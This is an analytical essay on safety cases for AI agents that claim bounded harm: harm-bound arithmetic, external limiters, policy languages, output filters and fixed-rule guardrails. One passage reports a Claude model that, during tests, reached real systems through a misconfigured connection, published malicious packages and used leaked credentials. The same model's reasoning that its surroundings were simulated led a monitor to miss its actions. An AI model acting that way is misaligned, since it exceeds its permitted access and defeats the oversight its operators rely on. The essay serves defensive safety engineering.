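# Safety cases that claim bounded harm instead of guaranteed safety for AI agents

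## Safety cases, AI agents and the difficulty of proving correct behaviour

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries write safety cases to show regulators and their own managers why a system should be allowed to run. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have taken a growing interest in writing them for AI. An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as payments, databases, code or machines, with little step-by-step human direction. Safety cases for agents are hard to write because nobody can yet prove that an agent will always act correctly. Some arguments for the safety of agents therefore claim instead that harm will stay below a stated limit, whatever the agent does.

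### The parts of a safety case and their origin

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts. The top-level claim, which they call "objectives", is what the case sets out to establish. The evidence is the tests, records and analyses that bear on that claim, and the argument explains why the evidence is enough. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds.

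Suppose a shop lets an agent answer complaints and pay refunds. The shop's top-level claim might be that wrongful refunds will never cost it more than £2,000 in a day. The argument is that every refund goes through one payment service, which blocks any refund that would take the day's total above £2,000, and that wrongful refunds cannot exceed total refunds. The shop could offer as evidence the service's settings, the results of attempts to push refunds past the cap, and a permissions record showing that the agent's account cannot change the cap. The case covers only refunds made by this shop through this service. If someone later lets the agent hand out discount codes too, the case no longer covers everything the agent can do.

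Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case be about outcomes, so a checklist could not replace it. A developer who reports that the agent passed every standard test still has to explain why passing those tests makes it safe enough. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them otherwise.

Safety cases come from British nuclear regulation. In 1957 one of the plutonium-producing reactors at Windscale caught fire. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, the fire led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the nuclear industry in 1965. Under the site licence conditions that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces, an operator must still produce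 an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and must arrange to review it periodically.

The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. Slides by the security firm NCC Group (2026) trace the idea to that disaster, though the nuclear industry had adopted it two decades earlier. According to Buhl and colleagues, assurance in such industries had until then mostly meant following design rules, and a series of accidents persuaded critics that this did not make companies examine their own systems closely.

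Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that some safety engineers think they breed false confidence because an adequate one is so hard to write or review. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where the document is a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps the argument. Even the nuclear industry seems to have had some trouble with this. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the regulator ONR announced that it had replaced two of its guides for inspectors with one, as part of an effort to turn safety cases back into practical documents that operators use.

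### Hazard, severity, probability and risk

Every serious safety case rests on a risk assessment. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. For example, an agent with permission to delete customer records is a hazard even before it deletes anything. Severity is how bad the harm would be, probability is how likely it is over a stated period, and risk combines the two. Engineers identify the hazards, assess and control the risk from each, and decide how much risk they will accept. Feakins and colleagues complain that much of the work on AI safety cases skips these steps and goes straight to testing the finished model.

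Developers can reduce a risk by making the harmful event rarer or less severe, and a safety case needs quite different evidence for each. The distinction matters even when the average loss is the same. An agent with a one-in-ten chance each year of losing £1,000 and an agent with a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of losing £1 million both lose £100 a year on average, but a large company might accept the first risk and refuse the second.

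### Why an agent's errors differ from a chatbot's

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) use a working definition of an agent as a system that receives a high-level goal from a person, breaks it into sub-tasks, acts by calling tools or other agents, observes the results, updates its plan and repeats until it is done. People check on it far less often than it acts.

A reader can usually catch and correct a chatbot's false statement. When an agent makes the same mistake in a bank account or a hospital's workflow, it acts on the mistake. The action may be hard to reverse, and the agent may repeat it or build on it before anyone notices. Syed and colleagues describe an agent that deletes active files because their names match "old", and another that gets stuck in a loop and makes 10,000 unintended calls to an outside service. These are illustrations, not measured incidents.

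Attackers make correct behaviour harder to prove. Agents read web pages, emails and documents as part of their work, and language models do not reliably distinguish the instructions they should follow from other instructions that appear in the text. Anyone who can put text in front of an agent may be able to choose its errors, so the usual assumption that components fail at random fits poorly.

### Three possible top-level claims

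The shop could claim that its refund agent always behaves correctly and never pays a refund that the customer is not owed. To justify this claim, it would need to know what the agent will do in every situation it might meet.

A weaker claim is that harm is improbable, for example that fewer than one in 10,000 refunds is wrongful. Measurements of agent reliability can support this kind of claim if the test conditions resemble the conditions of use. Buhl and colleagues sketch a far more demanding version for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, in which the probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people is below one in ten million per year.

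The shop could instead claim, as in the example above, that wrongful refunds cost at most £2,000 a day even if the agent misbehaves. This is a bounded-harm claim, and it would hold even if the agent erred all the time. The evidence for it concerns the payment service and the agent's permissions, which engineers understand much better than the agent itself. However, the claim gives no assurance against losses of up to £2,000 a day.

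### What a proof of correct behaviour would need

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what it would take to prove an AI system safe. Its approach has three components. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model, also mathematical, describes how the system's outputs change the world. Without one, a proof can cover only the outputs, not their consequences. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

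The framework's guarantee can be either a proof that the system always meets its specification or a sound upper bound on the probability that it does not. The framework grades verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) through various kinds of testing to level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check). Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong.

There are good reasons not to rely on tests. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its precautions within a day. Relying on tests also means assuming that the inputs in use will resemble those in the test. This assumption fails if conditions drift, or if a system can detect that it is being tested and behaves better during the test.

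Proving that an agent behaves correctly requires a specification of correct behaviour, which is hard to write. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. Engineers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but they would then have to extract beliefs from a neural network. "Harm" also has borderline cases. Engineers can pick a measurable proxy, but one that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for the proxy. Even for a simple refund agent, proving that it pays only refunds that customers are owed would require a model of whether parcels arrived and whether customers are telling the truth.

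### The objections, and how far the replies go

Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the framework only moves the problem, because the developer must now convince everyone that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds argues that this effort would be better spent asking directly what could go wrong. Dickson makes the same point at length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), citing among other examples the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had guarantees about the onboard software but none about the physical landing. Dickson expects guarantees about the world to hold over short periods at best.

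One of the framework's co-authors answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The main reply is that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, if a model assumes only that a temperature is below 50 degrees, a proof based on it holds in every situation where that is true. To handle cases where even such a model is wrong, a monitor can compare events with the model's predictions and switch to a simpler backup system when they diverge. Developers can also verify an agent for a short period, then shut it down or verify it again.

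A calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues shows why the length of the period matters for agents, which take many steps. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a thousand, that gives about 90% for 100 steps and about 37% for 1,000. The true probabilities may be much higher, but the proof establishes only these lower bounds.

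Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that they at least state theirs explicitly. This is true, but some approaches assume far more than others. The refund cap requires a payment service that counts correctly, but not a model of the customers. The monitor with its backup system, probably the most practical of the replies, surrounds the agent with something simpler, which is quite different from proving that the agent behaves correctly.

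Verification also has limits when the environment doesn't change. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI and must decide from the code alone whether each may run. The only rule is that a program must never perform one forbidden operation. A program could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden operation only if it finds one. That program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. A program can also run any other computation first and misbehave only if that computation stops. Certifying every safe program would therefore require predicting which computations never stop, which no checkable set of rules can do, although watching a program run will eventually catch any violation.

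A time limit makes checking possible, but a checker that is always right must take about as long on some programs as running them for the whole period. Pérez-Acle reports that in simulations on 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from adversarial programs rather than typical ones, and that the theorem gives no probability of harm. A gatekeeper also doesn't need a verdict on every program. It can use a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, and reject any program not on the list.

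### Where the programme stands in 2026

The main attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In 2024 it set out to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should only run behind verified "gatekeepers".

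ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has since dropped its own machine-learning work. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that frontier models were improving so fast that the capabilities it needed would probably arrive anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, the current director, Ammann, reports that the £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and has turned the programme towards making society more resilient. The programme runs until the end of 2027. In the funding call on its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA asks for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, which a separate team will attack.

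The wider idea still has support, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its research directions. But ARIA now mostly funds proofs about things that AI helps to build, such as software, and spends much less on proofs about how an AI agent will behave in the open world.

Proofs about software can still help with agents if the software sits between the agent and the outside world. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, treat the AI model as a black box that may return any action its interface allows, including the worst one, so they need no theory of the model's behaviour. They give a machine-checked proof that the surrounding software lets through only effects that comply with a stated policy. They did this for PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. The proof assumes that every outside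 effect passes through the interface they modelled. It does not cover bugs in the operating system or hardware, or whether what the agent writes is true.

### What output filtering leaves behind

A more common approach is to let the model generate freely and screen its outputs, but there are theoretical reasons to doubt that screening can catch everything harmful. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some language models can be built so that no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and that filtering outputs is also intractable in some natural settings.

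Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, measured how often harmful answers get past filters. They gave several models prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and let filters query the model up to 1, 4, 16 or 64 times per prompt before choosing one answer. The table gives the share of answers that were harmful with their simplest filter, which samples several answers and keeps the one that looks least risky.

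| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

More filtering helped a lot at first and then much less, and no combination of model and filter reduced harm to zero. Dutt and colleagues call the remaining harm a "harm floor". I would not rely on the exact numbers.

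The prompts were adversarial, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. The study used a keyword rule, with no human judges, to determine what counted as harmful, and the filters were also mostly simple keyword scorers. The curve was still falling slightly at the last of the four budgets, so the results do not show where it ends.

The filters also had to pick one of the model's own answers. A component that is allowed to refuse outright can always reduce the harm to zero by blocking everything, but this makes the agent useless. In practice, the hard part is blocking the harmful outputs and little else, because the filter then has to recognise harm. Enforcing the shop's £2,000 cap only requires adding up the refunds, without judging which ones are wrongful.

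## What a worst-case harm bound claims, premise by premise

A bounded-harm claim depends on a harm bound, which is a stated limit that the total harm from a deployment will not exceed over a stated period. The shop's limit of £2,000 a day on wrongful refunds is one example. "The agent can't do much damage" doesn't state a harm bound, because no loss would clearly refute it.

### Making the claim exact

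A developer who claims bounded harm has to say which harms the bound covers, who suffers them, how to measure them, over what period, and what sort of misbehaviour the bound must withstand. If any of these is vague, the claim is weaker than it sounds.

*AgentDoG* (2026), which presents a framework for diagnosing unsafe behaviour in agents, sorts real-world harm into categories such as financial loss, injury, damage to reputation and disruption of public services. One category is harm from an agent failing to do its job, including by doing nothing. A refund agent that rejects every complaint never pays a wrongful refund, but it leaves customers without money that the shop owes them. A cap on refunds can't limit this harm. The shop would have to say openly that the claim excludes it or deal with it separately, for example by letting customers appeal to a member of staff.

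The cap also limits only the shop's losses. If the agent leaks a customer's address, that harms the customer but doesn't change the day's refund total. And a limit of $10,000 a day permits a loss of $3.65 million over a year if nobody stops the agent, so a daily limit means little unless the shop can also say how soon somebody would stop the agent.

A developer who claims a worst-case bound assumes that the agent may take any available action, in any order, including the order an attacker would choose. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) similarly assumes that an attacker can take over an agent completely but can't touch the separate systems that check identities and enforce permissions. To test those systems, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, right after its first legitimate call, so the results don't depend on whether a particular model would have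 fallen for the attack. This is the right kind of evidence for a bounded-harm claim, but it doesn't cover every threat. For example, a dishonest employee who can raise the refund cap is outside the claim unless the shop says otherwise.

### The argument and its five premises

The argument for a harm bound has five premises:

1. The developer has listed the harms that the claim covers and can measure them.
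2. Every route from the agent to those harms runs through a known channel, such as a payment service or an email account.
3. Each channel limits the number of actions, and the agent cannot raise the limit.
4. The loss from any single permitted action has a cap.
5. The limits add up across channels, copies of the agent and time.

Let N be the largest number of actions that a channel permits in the period, and L the greatest loss that one of those actions can cause. The channel can then contribute at most N × L to the total. With k channels, the total harm H satisfies

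H ≤ N₁L₁ + N₂L₂ + … + NₖLₖ

This formula contains no probabilities because it adds up the losses that would result if the agent took every action it could and each one went as badly as possible. Actual losses will usually be far lower. But if L has no cap for even one channel, the whole sum is useless.

The premise that the limits add up requires that a group of actions never do more harm together than the sum of what each could do alone, and this can easily fail. Muruaga gives the example of an agent that may read confidential documents and may also send email outside the company. Neither reading a document nor sending an ordinary email harms anyone, so a developer who considers the actions one at a time might set both losses at zero, even though together they can disclose the documents. The developer has to set the loss for each action at the worst outcome it could contribute to, or forbid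 the combination.

The cap on loss per action, L, must also hold for every action. *CASEL* (2026) describes a method for deciding which of an agent's tool calls can run without further checks. An optional ledger adds up the predicted harm of those calls and stops letting calls skip the checks once the total would exceed a budget. A short proof shows that the expected harm from the unchecked calls, meaning the average weighted by probability, then stays within the budget. But the proof works only if the predicted harm of each call is at least as high as its true expected harm. *CASEL* warns that a well-calibrated estimate doesn't meet this condition. Such an estimate is right on average, so it will be too low for some calls. The worst-case sum has a stricter requirement, because L must be at least as large as the actual loss every time, not just the expected loss.

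Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, distinguish a bound on the charges a ledger records from a bound on the losses that occur. Their ledger can guarantee that recorded charges stay within budget if it correctly identifies the acting agent, all copies of the agent draw on the same balance, repeated messages don't distort the count, and the charges come from a trusted source. It can bound actual losses only if the charges are also accurate. If it charges $100 for an action that can lose $1,000, the company could lose ten times its budget while the recorded total stays within it.

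### A refund agent with two limits

Suppose a larger US shop lets its agent pay up to 40 refunds a day of at most $250 each, and the payment service enforces both limits. Wrongful refunds can then cost the shop at most 40 × $250 = $10,000 a day. If staff take two days to notice a problem and freeze the agent's account, the bound for the whole incident is $20,000. The shop might recover some of the money afterwards, but the bound doesn't assume it will.

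The premises are easy to check here. The only harm in the claim is money paid out, the agent can pay it out only through the payment service, and the service receives the amount of each refund before approving it. That last fact makes refunds unusually easy, because very few actions specify their maximum loss in advance.

Even so, small details can break the bound. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, part of the documentation for Amazon's agent platform, gives a very similar example in Cedar, a language for writing permissions. The rule lets one named user process refunds of up to $500. As InfoQ (2026) explains, Cedar evaluates each request without regard to earlier ones. The rule therefore caps L but not N. An agent could pay 1,000 refunds of $499 and lose $499,000 without breaking the rule.

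The platform now also supports Dogwood, a policy language that can take earlier actions into account. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a Dogwood rule can block an action after a set number of uses or keep a running total under a budget, but it considers only actions in the same session. If the shop's agent started a new session with each customer, a limit of 40 refunds per session would not cap refunds at 40 a day. AWS also warns that sessions don't carry over between accounts or between its data-centre regions.

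Running several copies of the agent raises the same problem. Three copies can lose $30,000 a day if each has its own counter, but $10,000 if they share one. Resetting the counter at midnight raises it too, because the agent can pay 40 refunds at 11:59 p.m. and another 40 two minutes later. A 48-hour delay in freezing the account can then span parts of three calendar days, which raises the bound for the incident from $20,000 to $30,000. Counting refunds over the previous 24 hours instead avoids this.

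American chemical plants that hold certain dangerous substances already have to analyse a worst case of roughly this kind, in which the largest quantity in a single vessel or pipe escapes. They can take account of administrative controls that limit how much the vessel holds, much as the shop relies on its refund cap. In its answer to *Do the quantities of interconnected vessels need to be aggregated?*, the Environmental Protection Agency says that plants don't have to add the quantities together, even if only a closed valve separates the vessels. This is sensible for analysing the failure of one vessel, but treating an agent's channels separately would be a mistake, because the agent can use all of them on the same day, and probably will if an attacker is choosing its actions.

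### Measuring exposure

To find L, the developer has to know the agent's exposure, meaning everything an action could damage. Engineers often call this the "blast radius". Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, define it as the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars within an action's reach. They argue that developers should count permissions the agent holds but doesn't normally use, because an attacker can use them. If an agent has only paid refunds for a year but its account can also edit customers' bank details, those details are part of its exposure.

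Even without an attack, agents use more authority than they need. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, report research in which agents kept to the least authority the task required in under 15% of requests. They attribute this to tool design. A narrow tool requires the agent to specify a folder or an account, while a broad one requires little or no input, so the broad one is easier to call. A developer should therefore measure exposure by what the permissions allow, even if the task would never require most of it.

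Some measures of blast radius don't fit the formula. Muruaga gives each resource a score between 0 and 1 and gives the agent a cumulative budget. The agent's "maximal blast radius" is the set of resources it may use whose scores fit within the remaining budget. Muruaga proves that this set never grows when one agent delegates work to another. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) ranks attacks on data-analysis agents on a five-level scale by how far their effects spread. An attack at the third level, for instance, reaches the agent's sandbox but not the computer that hosts it.

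These scales are useful for comparing designs and attacks. But two attacks at level two don't add up to one at level four, and a score of 0.3 doesn't correspond to any particular number of dollars or records. Someone still has to convert the levels and scores into amounts of harm before there is a harm bound.

### What changes when the agent can send email

Now suppose the shop gives its refund agent an email account for writing to customers and limits the agent to 40 emails a day. The agent can also look up any of the shop's 100,000 customers.

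Limiting the number of emails puts no obvious cap on the loss from each one, because a single email could carry all 100,000 records. Whoever receives them can copy them, sell them or use them for fraud for years, and the shop can't control this. Cutting the limit from 40 emails to one would therefore barely change the worst case.

If the agent can also read incoming mail, the list of channels may be wrong too. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK* that an agent with permission to read email could use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to extract password reset links. A reset link could give the agent access to an account that nobody thought it could reach.

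One remedy is to forbid dangerous combinations of actions. Muruaga's system records an agent's actions during a session and blocks listed combinations, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside the company. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated attacks on agents that use tools, data theft fell from 75–100% of attempts to zero in all four domains tested. The share of legitimate tasks that the agents completed also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. Muruaga's proof covers only listed combinations, so it depends on the list being complete.

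This remedy doesn't suit the refund agent very well, because the agent has to read a customer's order to answer the complaint. Restricting what the agent can read would be better. If a gateway outside the agent releases at most 40 customers' orders a day, and the agent can't get customer data any other way, it can disclose at most 40 new orders a day, whatever it writes in its emails. This is a real harm bound, but it is measured in customers rather than dollars, and the shop still can't say what a disclosure will cost each customer.

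### Persuasion, shipped code and harms with no common unit

An agent can also use email to persuade people to act. An agent with a $250 limit might talk a manager into approving a $5,000 refund, or talk a customer into sending savings to a fraudster. The manager and the customer act with their own permissions, so the limits on the agent's account don't apply. Adding "messages to people" to the list of channels hardly helps, because the loss from one message could be as large as any its reader is able to cause.

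Nagaraj and Lee find a similar problem in a model where a compromised agent can spread harm by persuading other agents as well as through technical connections. Once persuasion alone is contagious enough, cutting the technical connections no longer contains the spread. The shop could also cap the manager's approvals to bound its own losses, but it has no such control over its customers' bank accounts.

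Harm from faulty code is hard to bound for a different reason. A coding agent may introduce a fault with one small change to a product, and every customer who installs the update then gets the fault. N is one, but L grows with the number of installations, which the developer may not know. Releasing the update to 100 customers first would limit the damage only if the fault shows up before the wider release.

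A recent case involved both unlimited copying and an unlisted channel. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded three versions of a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security vendor's database.

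Any harm bound for that test would have wrongly assumed that the model had no route to the outside world. A limit on uploads would not have repaired the bound. Three uploads reached 15 systems, and a limit of three would not have prevented them from reaching 15,000.

Even harms that are easy to count can be hard to add together. Nagaraj and Lee imagine an agent that, in a single session, leaks credentials, sends money to the wrong place and breaks a compliance rule. They argue that no defensible exchange rate converts these harms into one another, and that a developer who picks a rate anyway is hiding a value judgement inside a constant. They therefore keep a separate limit for each kind of harm. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler likewise allow the charge for an action to be a list of numbers when money, data loss and legal exposure can't share a unit.

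The shop could therefore claim that it will lose at most $10,000 a day in wrongful refunds and that the agent will disclose at most 40 customers' orders a day. The formula can bound each harm in its own unit, but it can't determine whether the two limits together are acceptable. Somebody has to decide that, and it seems better to do so openly than to hide the decision in a rate for converting disclosed orders into dollars.

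### The objection that frontier AI has no natural bounds

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025) raise a more basic doubt, about whether developers of frontier AI can estimate the worst case reasonably well. They were writing in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, but the views are their own. They argue that most human projects have bounded results. A bridge may collapse and kill people, but it won't kill a billion, and its builders can estimate the worst case reasonably well. Developers of frontier AI can't, they argue, because they can only guess at a new model's properties in advance. Developers can list the dangerous scenarios they think of, but the list will be incomplete. Collman and colleagues put the upper bound on the harm at the extinction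 of all life on Earth.

Collman and colleagues criticised the safety frameworks that five AI companies had published by early 2025. They note, for example, that Anthropic recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models in its framework but left persuasion out of its commitments because it considered the subject not yet well enough understood. A gap like this would invalidate a harm bound, because leaving out a route to harm makes the sum too low by an unknown amount.

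A safety case covers only its stated scope, which Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call "a given context of operation" in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. The model behind the refund agent might be able to cause severe harm in other settings, but the shop's claim covers only wrongful refunds through one payment service. The harm from those refunds is limited, as is the damage from a collapsing bridge.

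This reply seems right for the refund agent, as long as the agent is confined to the deployment that the claim describes. The reply depends more on that condition as models become more capable, and the Anthropic incidents show that developers can be wrong about whether it holds. Lee and colleagues also observe that traditional safety cases depend on well-specified system boundaries, which modern AI systems tend to lack. For example, a coding agent with open internet access can act through too many channels to fit on a short list.

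The reply also does little for a company training a frontier model or releasing one to the public for almost any purpose. Collman and colleagues were mainly concerned with such companies, and the refund agent example does not address their concern. A developer who wants a harm bound for a broad deployment would first have to narrow the deployment considerably.

### Inability claims and insured limits

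A harm bound differs from a claim that the model is incapable of doing harm, though the two are easy to confuse. *Safety Cases* (2024) treats inability as one of four kinds of argument for the safety of an AI system, alongside control, trustworthiness and deference. A developer might claim that a model can't write working malware, and support the claim with tests of the model. Collman and colleagues object that such tests show only the least a model can do. A model that fails a task today may succeed with better prompting or further training. Lee and colleagues add that many companies rely on models from outside suppliers, who may update them without notice, so the model in use may no longer be the one the company tested.

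The refund bound is much less affected by these changes. The shop could switch to a far more capable model and the limit would still be $10,000 a day, as long as the new model couldn't break into the payment service or trick somebody into raising the cap. That condition is itself a small inability claim, so the two kinds of claim aren't entirely separate. An inability claim can also cover harms that can't be capped. If a model really were very bad at persuasion, for example, the shop would have much less to fear from its emails.

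An insured limit caps what the insurer pays after an incident, and has no effect on how much harm the incident can do. Suppose the shop buys insurance that pays up to $1 million after a data breach. If a breach does $5 million of damage, the shop and its customers bear the other $4 million.

More generous insurance would only move more of the loss to the insurer. Nagaraj and Lee make a similar point about capital, the money that banks hold to absorb losses. Capital works because a bank loses money, which can be replaced later, but money can't make a leaked dataset secret again. To prevent that kind of harm, the shop has to stop the agent from sending the data.

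## Whether the limits are enforced outside the agent

A harm bound holds only if something stops the agent when it reaches the limit. A limiter is a component outside the agent that blocks or caps the agent's actions and cannot be changed by the agent. In the refund example, the payment service is the limiter. If the shop had only told its agent to stay under $10,000 a day, there would be no limiter, and the $10,000 would be a guess about how the agent behaves.

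### What a limiter has to do

In computer security, a component that enforces limits from outside the program it controls has long been called a reference monitor. The standard requirements are that every action that matters must pass through it, the program must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be simple enough for people to verify.

The shop could fail any of these. If the agent can also issue gift cards through a marketing tool, the payment service still caps refunds at $10,000 but doesn't limit gift cards. If the agent can edit the file that sets the cap, it can raise the cap. The agent can also get around a limit by supplying the facts that the service checks. For example, if the service limits each refund to the price of the order but takes that price from the agent's request, the agent can overstate the price.

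*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for the "execution boundary", the last point at which a system can refuse an action before it affects the outside world. Under this standard, the agent must submit a complete action, with the exact amount and recipient, before a checker considers it. If the checker approves, the system can issue a single-use permit for that action only. The system refuses the action if evidence is missing, expired or conflicting.

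Single-use permits matter because agents can act at the same moment. Suppose the shop's agent has paid $9,800 today and two copies of it each request another $200. A payment service that checks both requests before recording either one would approve both, and the total would reach $10,200. Wu and colleagues tested a related case by making 32 simultaneous attempts to use one permit in each of 100 trials. Exactly one attempt succeeded in every trial. They ran the test on a small demonstration program, so it shows that the design can work but not that any production system implements it correctly.

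### Prompts, learned filters and fixed rules

Developers can write a limit into the agent's prompt, have a second model screen the agent's actions, or enforce the limit in ordinary code. A prompt is the weakest of these because it works only if the agent keeps track of the instruction and follows it. If the agent tries to pay a $300 refund that exceeds its limit, the prompt can't block the payment.

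A learned filter sits outside the agent, but nobody can say in advance which actions it will miss. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic ran several of its safeguards over the records of three of the break-ins that occurred during its cybersecurity tests. The filter that screens actions in its coding product would have blocked 66% of one model's actions, 55% of another's and 7% of a third's. Anthropic thinks this would have been enough to stop or redirect the attack in two of the three cases. Its filters for cyber misuse would have blocked all three attacks.

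One of the monitors that review records afterwards did much worse, flagging only about 1% of the actions of Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%. The model's mistaken claim had apparently led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated too.

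Persuasion can't raise a refund cap enforced by a deterministic rule, because the rule always gives the same answer for the same request and running total. An engineer can check that a $250 cap allows a total of $250.00 and rejects $250.01. The difficulty is stating the requirement exactly.

### How many requirements fixed rules can express

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, investigated how often this is possible. They call fixed rules "symbolic guardrails". They first reviewed 80 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for the safety and security of agents. In 61% of them, the agent received no safety requirements. Another 24% stated only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term. Only five gave agents checkable rules that applied across tasks, and all five were for agents with a narrow job.

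Hong and colleagues then studied three narrow agents in detail: an airline assistant, a voice assistant for cars and an assistant for medical records. The medical benchmark had no safety policy, so they used language models to write one. Across the three policies, they judged that fixed rules could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, or 74%. Most of these rules were very simple, such as checking that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. Only five of the 93 requirements needed more elaborate checks, such as tracking the order of actions or the flow of information.

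They also ran the agents with the policy in the prompt, first without the rules in code and then with them. These are the results for GPT-5, a 2025 model.

| Agent | Requirements that rules could enforce | Tasks with a violation, without rules | Tasks completed without rules | Tasks completed with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
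| Medical records | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The violations in the table are breaches of requirements that a rule could have enforced. They fell to zero with the rules in place because the rules rejected every call that would have counted as a violation. The agents also completed at least as many tasks as they did without the rules. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because a blocked agent receives an error message explaining the problem and can try something else. The airline improvement is small enough to be due to chance.

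Newer models probably break fewer of the rules in their prompts. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut the airline agent's violations from 52% of tasks to 20%. But a worst-case claim assumes that the agent misbehaves, so even a very low violation rate can't support one.

The 74% figure comes from three narrow agents, one of which had a machine-written policy. It gives every requirement equal weight, so the worst harms could lie in the other 26%. Those requirements mostly concern tone, made-up information, following a procedure or common sense. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and no simple rule can recognise every way of asking. Hong and colleagues point out that a developer could block compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". That rule is enforceable, but it would infuriate customers who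 use other words.

Bounding harm requires much less than a full policy. The airline could cap total compensation per day, like the shop with its refunds, without judging individual requests.

Some of the study's rules would need changes before they could support a worst-case claim. For example, the cancellation tool checks who owns a ticket by comparing the owner's number with a customer number that the agent supplies. This catches mistakes, but a hijacked agent could supply the owner's number unless something outside the agent had established who the customer was. Taking the number from the customer's login would be safer.

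### Whether training can do the job instead

Li and Zhao argue that training the model can't make an agent's actions safe. Training a model to refuse works for harmful text, they say, because the harm is in the text. When an agent deletes an account, the harm depends on whether the user authorized it, and the command looks the same either way. In their notation, an action *a* exercises authority auth(*a*), the user has granted authority *A*, and the action is unauthorized if auth(*a*) is not contained in *A*. They argue that the model's input doesn't include *A*, so training can only teach the model to react to suspicious-looking words.

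Research has found that training models to resist planted instructions can backfire. When attackers avoided the usual warning words, one model with this training deleted accounts in 78% of attacks, while the original model refused. Models with this training also failed at the first step on 47–77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model.

The argument seems too strong as stated, because a developer can state in the prompt what authority the agent has, as Hong and colleagues did, and better models then respect those limits more often. But a bounded-harm claim needs only the weaker conclusion that the model's training can't be one of its premises, since the claim has to hold even when the model ignores the prompt.

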